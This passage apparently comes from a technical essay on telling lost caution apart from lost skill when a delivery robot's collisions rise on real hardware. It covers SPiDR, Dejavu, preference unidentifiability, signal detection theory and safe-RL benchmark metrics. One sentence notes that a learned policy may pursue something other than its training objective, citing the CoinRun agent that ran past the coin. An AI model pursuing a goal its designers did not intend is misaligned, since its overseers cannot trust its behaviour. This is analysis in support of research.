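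On the other reading, the robot has lost control. It detected the person and gave up progress to avoid a collision, but its brakes could not stop it in time. This reading keeps caution separate from the condition of the floor, but it also implies, awkwardly, that a robot that slides into people every day and never lengthens its margin is still cautious. People would call a human driver careless for driving on ice as if it were dry tarmac, even if the driver braked as soon as they saw a pedestrian.

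The driver, however, knows about the ice, and some robots can get this information too. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) describes a method that estimates friction from a robot's own movement as it walks, and tests it on the four-legged robot KAIST HOUND. If the delivery robot had such an estimate, correctly predicted that it would slide, and still waited until 0.35 metres, it would not be cautious enough. If it had no information about the floor, its caution would be intact, but it would have less control than in the simulator and a wrong estimate of its own braking. This second reading fits the definition of caution as a response to predicted harm, with skill held fixed.

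A longer delay in the motors could also make the robot unsafe. On the good floor, where μ is 0.8, the robot has just under 10 centimetres to spare, which it covers in about 48 milliseconds at full speed. An added delay slightly longer than that would cause a collision, and the failure to yield would look much the same in a log of violations as one caused by low friction.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

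The most direct attempt to handle changed physics in advance is SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". As and colleagues begin with an upper limit on what a policy can cost in the real world:

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + [γL/(1 − γ)] × E[D(s, a)]

C_real(π) is the expected total cost of policy π on the physical robot, and C_sim(π) is its expected cost averaged over the randomized simulators. The rest of the formula is an allowance for the mismatch in dynamics:

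- D(s, a) measures how far a simulator's prediction of the next state lies from what would really happen after action a in state s. It is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other. If both outcomes are certain, it is just the distance between them.
- E averages this distance over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in them.
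- L is a Lipschitz constant, the most by which expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead the calculation looks and the more a mismatch can matter.

For example, let γ be 0.99 and let L be 0.05 per metre. If the simulators misplace the robot by an average of 1 centimetre per step, the allowance is about 0.05. This equals the delivery robot's entire budget, so the bound would guarantee safety only if the policy had no cost in simulation.

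The bound is an upper limit, and the real cost may be much lower. It also requires expected future cost to change gradually with the robot's position, which is doubtful when the cost jumps from 0 to 1 on contact. And it has no term for differences in sensor readings, so it would not reflect the danger that glass walls pose to Spot.

### Why an average can hide the danger

Ordinary domain randomization keeps the average simulated cost within the budget d, but this average can be lower than the real cost. Suppose the delivery robot trains on ten simulated floors, nine with friction of 0.8 and one with 0.5, and always starts braking at 0.35 metres. It fails only on the slippery floor, so its average cost is 0.1 per run. If d is 0.1, the policy is within budget. If the floors in the real building are all as slippery as that one, the robot fails on every run and the cost is 1.

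The simulators may also share an error. As and colleagues construct an example with two actions, each of which leads either to a state that yields both reward and cost forever or to a state that yields neither. Suppose, for instance, that the first action leads to the costly state 55 per cent of the time in every simulator and 60 per cent of the time in reality, while the second does so 50 per cent of the time in every simulator and 55 per cent in reality. The budget allows 55 per cent. Training picks the first action because it yields more reward and just meets the budget in simulation, but the policy then exceeds the budget in reality. The same thing happens however small the error is. Averaging over the simulators does not cause this failure, because they are all wrong in the same way.

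Training in more varied simulations does not always solve the problem. In a simulated car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with domain randomization still broke the limit when tested.

### A penalty for disagreement

Nobody can calculate D(s, a) before deployment, because it depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR uses disagreement among the simulators as a stand-in. At each training step, the algorithm gives the current state and action to several simulators with different physical settings. Each one predicts the next state. The algorithm computes the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds these variances to get a disagreement score u(s, a). It then trains the policy with a padded cost:

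c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + βu(s, a)

Here c is the ordinary cost and β sets the degree of pessimism. To stay within the unchanged budget d, a policy must now avoid violations in simulation and also spend little time in situations where the simulators' predictions differ.

The braking robot shows why this tends to produce slower movement. Suppose the whole stop counts as one step, and three simulators have friction coefficients of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. At 2 metres per second, they predict stopping distances of about 41, 31 and 25 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, each distance is a quarter as long and the variance between them is a sixteenth as large. A policy can therefore avoid most of the penalty by slowing down, without any information about the real floor's friction.

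As and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way will stay within the budget in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the true allowance for mismatch. The disagreement score meets that condition only under further assumptions, including that the real dynamics are close to the randomized ones. If every simulator has the same flaw, their disagreement may be low even though they are all wrong.

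Someone must also choose β. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then lower it in trials on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without real-world data if the initial β is large enough, but the final value depends on data from the trials.

### Results on a race car and a walking robot

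To test SPiDR on the remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, As and colleagues trained with five random seeds. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and harder crashes incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost rose whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs might hit each other, and did not account for bystanders.

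| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Reward | Progress towards the goal, with a bonus for reaching it | Following the commanded movements |
| Cost | Energy of collisions, plus leaving the arena | Joints close to their limits |
| Domain randomization | Over budget, and often overshot the goal | Over budget, with a loss of reward similar to SPiDR's |
| SPiDR | Within budget, with higher reward | Within budget, and completed every trial without falling |
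| Another baseline | Training with a smaller budget lowered the cost, but not enough | RAMU followed commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest |

The researchers repeated the experiment on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm and found the contrast in cost again. The comparison with RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under uncertainty, is weaker because RAMU trained its policy in a single simulator without randomization, which As and colleagues think is probably why the robot fell so often.

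The smaller-budget baseline is more informative, because shrinking the budget d is the obvious way to make a policy more cautious. On the car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and zero. At zero, the training algorithm never found a policy that met the constraint. They add that a smaller budget amounts to the same penalty everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR concentrates its penalty where the simulators disagree.

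### What a successful remedy leaves open

The race car's violations probably came from its dynamics rather than poor hazard perception, since a motion-capture system measured its position and the obstacles stayed in fixed places. The policies trained with domain randomization had respected the budget in simulation, but on the track they often overshot the goal, which looks like a loss of control. Yet SPiDR did better on the car without changing the tyres, the motors or the simulators' physics, a result that As and colleagues attribute to more conservative and hence slower policies.

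A method can therefore reduce violations by adding caution to compensate for uncertain dynamics. A fall in violations after such a change does not prove that the robot had lost its caution. Grippier tyres would also have let the delivery robot stop in time, but that would not mean its tyres had changed.

SPiDR's penalty applies wherever the simulators disagree, whether or not anything nearby could be harmed, so its effect is slightly different from caution. As and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may avoid states that are actually safe. Curcio and colleagues observed a similar effect without any penalty for disagreement when they added random noise to a quadrotor's observations and actions during training. The resulting controller flew more smoothly and, in their view, more conservatively on the physical drone. The controller trained without noise was faster but strayed further from its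 course.

Other remedies correct the simulator's physics. He and Xu describe SimOpt, a 2019 method that adjusts randomized simulators until their runs match real ones. If violations fall after such a repair, inaccurate dynamics become a more plausible cause, but weak caution could still be to blame, because better control can compensate for it. A reckless robot, for example, may steer well enough to miss people. Telling these cases apart requires ablation experiments that change one component at a time.

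### Testing a policy before it takes control

Newer work tries to establish whether a policy is safe enough before it controls the robot. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, assumes that an older, safe policy is already running in the real setting. It estimates the new policy's cost, such as its collision rate, by reweighting the old policy's records. Suppose the old policy brakes late on 20 per cent of runs and the new one would do so on 60 per cent. Each recorded late-braking run then counts three times, and each early-braking run counts half. If late braking leads to a collision on 10 per cent of runs and early braking on 1 per cent, the estimated collision rate rises from 2.8 per cent under the old policy to 6.4 per cent under the new one. Dejavu approves the new policy only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is within the limit.

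Because the records come from the real setting, an inaccurate simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, though the test may need more data. Tangri and Calliess have so far tested Dejavu only in simulation. They used one simulator in place of the real world and trained in another that was deliberately optimistic. Dejavu met its safety guarantee across three tasks. SPiDR also stayed safe, but it earned less reward and needed its penalty tuned for each task. Dejavu's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. It also assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed, so records from before the floor was polished could make its test unreliable.

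Curcio and colleagues check the policy in the simulator, as part of training. They draw random starting states and disturbances from a stated range and look for failures. They add any failure to the training set and start the check again. After about 460 runs in a row without a failure, they can state with 99 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of such cases. Controllers that passed then worked on a physical cart-pole and a physical quadrotor, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. The statistical guarantee covers only the simulated range, so it would not extend to a floor more slippery than any the simulator included.

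## Why a count of violations cannot reveal its cause

The delivery robot fails to yield in 5 of 100 runs in simulation and in 20 of 100 in the building. A mathematical result about human preferences implies that its engineers could not find the reason even from a perfect record of its behaviour, let alone from a log of every movement in ten thousand runs, unless they also assumed something about the robot. They are, however, in a better position to make such assumptions than someone who studies people.

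### Every reward fits every behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward behind somebody's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. Most inverse methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, although people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without knowing which mistakes the person tends to make.

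Their argument divides the person into two parts. A reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's competence, ignorance and bias. The two together produce the behaviour π:

p(R) = π

They then give the observer the unrealistic advantage of knowing the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Further watching would add nothing, so the only task left is to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

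Theorem 1 of the paper shows why the observer can't do this. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, is to choose a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Any behavior is therefore compatible with any set of wishes, if there is no limit on the ways the person may be bad at fulfilling them.

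Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the best action nor the person's preferences. Other ambiguities disappear once researchers have observed an optimal agent in enough environments, but the ambiguity in Theorem 1 can remain however much they observe. It also means that, whatever a would-be helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

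### Why simpler explanations do not help

One reply is that most of these planners are absurd, and that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function and output the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.

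Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a few extra lines of code are enough to build each of them from the policy:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and simply behaves as π prescribes.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
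- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person dislikes everything they do and unfailingly chooses the worst option.

Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also leaves behaviour unchanged, and it adds only a double negation to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's preferences from one that reverses them.

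These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negation are short to write. The final step, that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting how much detail a sensible pair must contain, including the size of every bias, and how much people disagree about what is rational. This support is rather weak, because a long explanation could still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. But even if the conjecture is false, the absurd pairs are still about as simple as the sensible one, so simplicity gives little reason to reject them.

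### Two robots with the same number of collisions

For the delivery robot, the planner corresponds to detecting people, predicting collisions and controlling the wheels. The reward function corresponds to the value of a prompt delivery and the weight λ given to a collision.

Suppose a careful but clumsy robot tries to yield to all 100 people it meets and slides into 20 of them. A careless but skilled robot also meets 100 people, but it tries to yield to only 40 and steers around the other 60 at full speed, clipping 20 of them. Both robots have 20 collisions, so the count doesn't distinguish them, even though it would be easy to record that the first braked 100 times and the second 40.

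Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers the harder case in which different causes produce the same whole log. A robot that brakes too late on a polished floor might give collisions a large weight but overestimate how well its brakes work, or it might estimate its brakes correctly and accept the risk. If both versions would start braking at the same distance in every situation, we could not tell them apart by observing more of their movements.

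The absurd pairs have robot versions too. An indifferent robot would react to each camera image in a fixed way and value nothing. A greedy robot would want to hit exactly those 20 people and yield to the other 80, and be skilled enough to do it. An anti-greedy robot would dislike every movement it made. Reversing the signs in the careful robot's case gives a robot that wants collisions and late parcels, but is so bad at getting what it wants that it usually protects people and delivers on time. Engineers can dismiss that last explanation because they know how people build robots, but the log doesn't record that information.

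### What engineers can find out

Engineers can look up a robot's training objective, unlike a person's reward function, because they wrote it. They know that the delivery robot was rewarded for deliveries and penalized for collisions. But the policy may have learned to pursue something other than the objective that shaped it, as happened with the CoinRun player that ran past the coin.

The theorem also allows the planner to be any function, but engineers can measure much of a robot's planner directly. They can command the robot to brake on the polished floor, or test its camera on people standing against a bright window, when it has no delivery to make. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, assume that someone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward, except for preferences that would never affect any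 action.

Under the earlier rule, the robot yields when λp > b, where b is the value of avoiding a delay. Suppose, for example, that b is 1, and that the robot yields when it estimates the collision probability p as 0.10 but drives on when it estimates it as 0.08. Then λ must be between 10 and 12.5. Without the two estimates, the same two decisions would put no useful limit on λ.

Engineers can also intervene, for instance by fitting tyres with more grip. Intervention alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because the theorem applies even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Intervention helps when engineers can also say what it leaves unchanged. New tyres don't change the weights of a policy network, so it is reasonable to assume that they don't change the robot's caution. That assumption would be less safe for a human driver, who may notice the extra grip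 and decide to go faster. Later tests rely on similar assumptions. They either keep the required movement the same and change the danger, or replace one component at a time.

Finally, engineers can look inside the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate why this is useful with a poker player, Alice, who has an excellent hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice might stay in the hand because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might stay in because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judges from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. She does the same thing whether she wants to win or lose.

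They write a short program for each Alice. One stays in if the cards give her more than an even chance of winning, and the other stays in if Bob's behaviour gives her less than an even chance. Anyone who read the programs could tell the two Alices apart, provided the variables meant what their names suggest. A planning system such as PlaNet comes fairly close to this. A single network that turns images into motor commands has no named variables, and an engineer who finds that part of it responds strongly when the robot is near people may not know what that part represents.

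The indifferent pair may not be absurd for such a network, because "a fixed reaction to each observation" is a fair description of a policy whose weights never change. Such a policy can still be cautious, since caution is a disposition. But anyone who attributes a collision to lost caution has to say what they are holding fixed and how they know it stayed fixed.

### Separating discrimination from a threshold

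Signal detection theory is a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. The observer's evidence varies randomly from trial to trial but is higher on average when there was a tone. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The model thus separates two influences on accuracy: how well the evidence distinguishes tones from silence, which is an ability, and where the observer sets the criterion, which is a tendency.

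To separate lost caution from lost skill, researchers must test the robot both with and without a person present. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to every one. The person may have an excellent memory or may remember nothing, and only a test that includes new faces can settle this. The delivery robot's record has the same flaw. Every run included a person, so a robot that stopped for every object in the building would score perfectly.

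The hit rate H is the proportion of real signals to which the observer answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of other trials on which the observer does so. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. The model's two measures are

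d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The statistic d′ measures discrimination, and c gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Wixted compares a participant who is right about 84 per cent of both old and new faces with one who recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. The first participant has the better average score, 84 per cent against 74, but both have a d′ of about 2, and the second is more willing to say "old".

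Suppose the engineers add 100 runs in which the delivery robot passes a harmless object, such as an empty cardboard box beside its route. Yielding to a person counts as a hit, and yielding to a harmless object counts as a false alarm.

| | Yields to people | Yields to harmless objects | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Hardware, if discrimination is weaker | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
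| Hardware, if the threshold is laxer | 80% | 0.7% | 3.29 | 0.80 |

In both hardware cases the robot fails to yield to 20 people in 100, so a count of violations can't separate them. With weaker discrimination, people and boxes produce more similar evidence, and the robot also stops for many boxes. With a laxer threshold, it distinguishes people from boxes as well as before but needs stronger evidence before it stops for either. (Psychologists call a positive c "conservative", since the observer is reluctant to say "yes". Here "yes" means yielding, so a robot with a "conservative" criterion is the less cautious one.)

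If the robot's evidence translates into accurate probabilities, c can also be related to λ. With equal numbers of people and boxes, a c of 0 means that the robot yields once a person is more likely than a box. A c of 0.80 with a d′ of 3.29 means that it yields only when the probability of a person exceeds about 93 per cent. If driving on always hits a person who is there, and b is again 1, λ has dropped from 2 to about 1.07. If discrimination weakens but c stays at 0, the robot still yields at 50 per cent, so λ is still 2.

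A hundred harmless runs can distinguish a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent from one near zero, but are too few to measure a rate of 0.7 per cent. At that rate, the robot would usually stop for one box or none, and z has no finite value for a rate of zero. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience study, uses a standard remedy called the log-linear correction, which adds half an event to each count and one trial to each total. With 80 hits out of 100, the corrected d′ is about 3.4 if the robot stops for no boxes and about 3.0 if it stops for one.

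Researchers already apply the model to human drivers. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* describes a test in which 143 people tried to predict how road situations would develop. Their d′ differed with driving experience and between drivers with and without a record of offences. These results suggest that offenders differ from other drivers in how well they tell hazards from harmless situations, not just in how cautious they are.

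### What the model leaves out

A change in perception can shift c just as a change in caution can. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on whether the tails at its ends point outwards or inwards. They simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 or 7 centimetres were long. Each observer answered "long" if the perceived length exceeded a fixed criterion of 6 centimetres. The tails altered only the perceived length, but this shifted c and left d′ unchanged.

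Dim light could do the same to the delivery robot by making everything in the building look less like a person. Suppose it lowers the evidence by 0.80 standard deviations for people and boxes alike. With its old threshold, the robot would yield to 80 per cent of people and 0.7 per cent of boxes. These are the same rates as in the table for a laxer threshold, although the fault lies entirely in hazard perception. Before engineers read a higher c as lost caution, they need to check that the evidence hasn't shifted. If the robot has a separate person detector, they could compare the detector's confidence scores in the simulator with those in the building.

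The model also does not account for execution errors, because it treats the observed response as the decision. Suppose the robot in the building still decides to yield to 95 per cent of people and 5 per cent of boxes, but slides past in 15 of every 95 attempts to stop. A log of outcomes would show it yielding to 80 per cent of people and 4.2 per cent of boxes. The formulas would give a d′ of 2.57 and a c of 0.44, suggesting weaker discrimination and a laxer threshold, when only the robot's grip on the floor had changed. Engineers can avoid this mistake by recording when the robot commands its brakes as well as whether it stops in time.

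Another assumption is that the evidence has the same spread for people as for harmless objects. Suppose glare completely hides one person in six, so the robot responds to those scenes as it does to scenes with a box, but it perceives everyone else normally. It would then yield to 80 per cent of people and 5 per cent of boxes, giving a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. A pure failure of perception again looks partly like a laxer threshold. Engineers can't detect the problem from a single pair of rates, because the formulas give a d′ and a c for almost any pair. If the robot's threshold is adjustable, they can measure H and F at several settings and check whether the results follow the model's predicted curve.

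Real encounters also don't fit neatly into yes or no. A robot may slow down without stopping, or yield half a second late, and a person 20 metres away is less of a hazard than one stepping out of a doorway. Someone has to classify these cases before calculating d′ or c, and classifying them differently could change the diagnosis.

### Random error that looks like a preference

Economists face a similar problem when they infer people's attitudes to risk from their choices. Several experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, argued that this relation may be spurious, because people with lower ability may make more random errors, and some tests make these errors look like risk aversion.

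Andersson and colleagues describe the design in an earlier working-paper version. They gave adults from the general Danish population two lists, each with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Every lottery had two equally likely prizes. The first choice on the first list was between a lottery that paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns and one that paid 5 or 60. The riskier lottery became more attractive further down each list, so a consistent person would switch to it at some point and stay with it. They measured risk aversion by the number of safe choices.

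On the first list, a person who cared only about the average payoff would make two safe choices and then switch to the risky option. Suppose someone with the same preferences picks at random with probability e on each choice. Random picks can make two of the safe choices risky and eight of the risky choices safe, so this person makes 2 + 3e safe choices on average. If e is 0.4, the average is 3.2, and the person seems more averse to risk than they are.

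The second list placed the switch point lower down, so somebody who cared only about the average payoff would make five safe choices. A moderately risk-averse person might make seven. With the same rate of random picking, their average number of safe choices falls to 6.2, which makes them seem less risk-averse than they are. On both lists, random picking moves the average towards five, the number expected from someone choosing entirely at random.

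The experiment produced the predicted reversal. 2,334 people completed the first experiment, and 1,396 of them completed the second about a year later. People with higher scores on a reasoning test made slightly fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073) and slightly more on the second (0.114). The direction also reversed among people who took part in both experiments, so a difference between the two groups can't explain it. When Andersson and colleagues combined the lists and fitted a model that let the amount of random error vary with ability, they found that higher ability went with less error but had no significant relation to risk aversion.

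These correlations are small, and the failure to find a relation doesn't prove that none exists. But the reversal is strong evidence that the design of a test can decide which preference people seem to have. A robot test can be distorted in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's caution and perception are as good as in simulation, but a fault replaces its decision with a coin toss in a third of its runs. It would then yield to 80 per cent of people and 20 per cent of boxes. The fault would look like recklessness in a test with only people, and like timidity in a test with only boxes. Testing with both would show that neither description fits, but a weaker ability to tell people from boxes would produce exactly the same rates.

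Another way to separate a preference from a mistaken judgement is to ask participants how risky they think a situation is. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and investing money. Each participant rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with the participants' actions. A model that underestimates risk would give a dangerous situation a low rating, whereas one that tolerates risk would give it a high rating and still act boldly.

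Apart from Grok 4, the models ranked in the same order of caution on all three tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments, so a measurement of caution on one task may not hold on another. The method also assumes that a model's danger rating is the judgement that guided its action. In the drone task, however, the models rated the danger only after the flight, when they could review how it had gone. Most robot policies output only movements, so engineers would have to use internal signals or further tests to infer what the robot had registered.

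## Measuring safety cost and task reward separately

If engineers also recorded whether the delivery robot delivered its parcels, they can learn something about the cause of its extra violations without a new experiment. A robot whose wheels no longer grip should deliver fewer parcels, while one that gives collisions less weight should deliver about as many as before, perhaps sooner. To see this difference, the engineers have to measure violations and deliveries separately.

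Suppose researchers instead combine task reward and safety cost into one score, giving one point for each delivery and subtracting two for each violation. A robot that delivers 93 parcels in 100 runs and commits 20 violations scores 53, the same as a robot that delivers 53 parcels and commits none. Changing the penalty only changes which robots tie. At one point per violation, the first robot scores 73, the same as a robot that delivers 73 parcels without a violation.

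Ray and colleagues object to any approach to safety that relies on a single reward score, because such a score mixes what the robot should achieve with what it must avoid. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost does not make the robot usefully safer. A limit on cost can reflect this point, but a fixed penalty added to the reward cannot.

### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

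*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits Safety Gym and two similar projects with popularising the practice of reporting task performance and accumulated cost together. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 to every other step. Ray and colleagues (2019) used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25, so a policy could average 25 unsafe steps per episode and still comply.

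"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes measuring average reward per episode, average cost per episode, and average cost per step over all of training. The third measure counts harm done while the robot is still learning, so it matters less for a policy that learns in simulation. The paper ranks every policy that exceeds the cost limit below every policy that stays within it. Among policies within the limit, one ranks above another if it improves on either reward or cost per step and is no worse on the other. Under this rule, a robot that never leaves its charging station would rank above one that delivers 93 parcels at slightly more than the allowed cost.

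Later benchmarks kept the two scores and refined them. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, more realistic camera images and tasks for several robots at once. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested each algorithm at three cost budgets instead of one. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists reward and cost side by side, marks results that another method beats when the two are considered together, and flags methods whose probability of staying safe is below 50 per cent. In *CRAX* (2026), some costs apply only when the robot exceeds a limit, such as a set speed, while others grow as it moves deeper into a hazardous area.

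### Normalized reward and normalized cost

A total reward of 20 may be excellent in one task and poor in another, so researchers rescale the scores before comparing them. Liu and colleagues use

R_norm = 100 × (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

C_norm = (C + ε) / (d + ε)

R is the policy's average total reward, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards the researchers have observed for the task. C is again the policy's average total cost, and d is its budget. The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A normalized cost of 1 means the policy uses exactly its budget.

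Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers, so r_min is 0 and r_max is 1 per run, and its safety budget is 0.05 violations per run. With 93 deliveries and 5 violations in 100 simulated runs, its normalized reward is 93 and its normalized cost is 1. With 20 violations in 100 hardware runs, its normalized cost is 4.

Other papers use different reference points. Ji and colleagues divide the reward by that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that they trained without a cost limit. Ray and colleagues also use PPO as the reference, but for cost they divide the excess over the budget by PPO's excess. If a PPO-trained delivery robot had a cost of 0.45, the hardware robot's cost of 0.20 would be normalized to 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38, in Ray and colleagues' paper and to 4 in Ji and colleagues' paper.

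A comparison between simulation and hardware therefore needs the same r_min, r_max and d in both settings. Liu and colleagues fix the extremes for each task, so changing the dataset doesn't change the scale. If engineers took r_max from the best policy they had tried on the physical robot, and that policy delivered only half its parcels, it would still score 100 and the score wouldn't show the loss. If the budget is zero, even a tiny cost becomes enormous when divided by ε. *SB-TRPO* sets the budget of every competing method to zero, and in such cases the plain cost is easier to interpret.

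### The four outcomes

Average cost and average reward still don't show whether the violations happened in successful or failed runs. Lyu and colleagues record whether the robot completed its task in each run and whether it broke a hard safety limit, so each run is a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. If the delivery robot clips somebody and then delivers the parcel, the run counts as an unsafe success under this scheme, while an ordinary benchmark would count it simply as a success.

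The unsafe share of successes is the number of unsafe successes divided by all successes, and the unsafe share of failures is the same ratio for failed runs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe successes both as a share of all runs and as a share of successes. The share of all runs can be low simply because a robot often fails. On a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the model OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe success per run, 10.8 per cent, but it completed only 69 per cent of its runs, and many of its violations occurred in the runs it failed.

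Here are two ways in which the delivery robot could reach 20 violations in 100 runs on hardware.

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | All violations | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3% (3 of 93) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Hardware, case A | 45 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 10% (5 of 50) | 30% (15 of 50) |
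| Hardware, case B | 75 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 19% (18 of 93) | 29% (2 of 7) |

In case A, deliveries fall from 93 to 50 and three quarters of the violations occur in failed runs. If successful and failed runs on hardware had the same violation rates as in simulation, 50 of each would produce about 1.6 and 14.3 violations, or 16 in total. The extra failures would then account for about 11 of the 15 extra violations. This estimate is rough because it relies on only seven simulated failures, but it points towards a general loss of skill, since a robot that slips, gets stuck and misses doorways will sometimes do so near people.

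Case A has other possible explanations. A dirty camera could make the robot both lose its way and miss people. Excessive caution might explain many of the 35 safe failures, because a robot that keeps stopping for shadows may run out of time, but it wouldn't explain the 15 unsafe ones. The robot may also have lost some caution along with its skill, which would be hard to notice because deliveries collapsed.

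Case B rules out a general loss of skill. The robot delivers as many parcels as it did in simulation, so it can still steer, turn and find the right room. All 15 extra violations occur in completed runs. But the robot may still be as cautious as it was in simulation. If it navigates with a laser scanner and detects people with a camera, a bright window could make it miss people without affecting its route. It could also have lost the skill of braking hard on a polished floor and still delivered 93 parcels, because most deliveries don't require it.

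To separate these possibilities from lost caution, engineers need to test robots in paired scenarios that require the same movement but differ in danger, and record the stage at which each run went wrong. They should also allow for chance, because a small general loss of skill could go unnoticed in 100 runs. If 93 of them succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 86 to 97 per cent by the Wilson method, which Fan and colleagues use for their rates.

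### Cumulative cost, time near danger and depth

The four outcomes treat a brush against a sleeve and a crash at full speed alike. They also ignore near misses. Lyu and colleagues address both problems by giving each hazard a safety margin q, such as the robot's distance from a person minus the smallest distance allowed. The robot is in violation when q is below 0, and in a warning zone when q is between 0 and a softer threshold ε. (This ε is unrelated to the small number in the formula for normalized cost.) With a single hazard and the simplest cost function, the cumulative cost of a run is

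CC = Σ max(0, ε − q)

At each time step, the sum increases by the amount the margin falls short of ε. When there are several hazards, Lyu and colleagues add up their weighted costs. They also measure risk exposure time, the number of steps in which any margin is below its soft threshold.

Neither figure gives the depth of the worst violation. Fan and colleagues illustrate the need for it with two contacts of 201 and 500 newtons, which both break a limit of 200. They score depth as

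depth = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit))

With the severe level for contact force set at 400 newtons, the first contact scores 0.005 and the second scores 1. Each run receives the score of its deepest violation.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from people, its warning zone extends to 0.5 metres, and contact counts as the severe level.

| | Cumulative cost | Steps near danger | Worst depth | Outcome |
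|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at 0.4 metres for 20 steps | 2.0 | 20 | 0 | Safe |
| Passes at 0.1 metres for 5 steps | 2.0 | 5 | 0.5 | Unsafe |

The cumulative costs are equal because each step of the closer pass adds four times as much cost. The first run looks worse by exposure time, and the second looks worse by depth. An engineer with only one of these numbers could judge either run worse, or see no difference between them, depending on which number it was.

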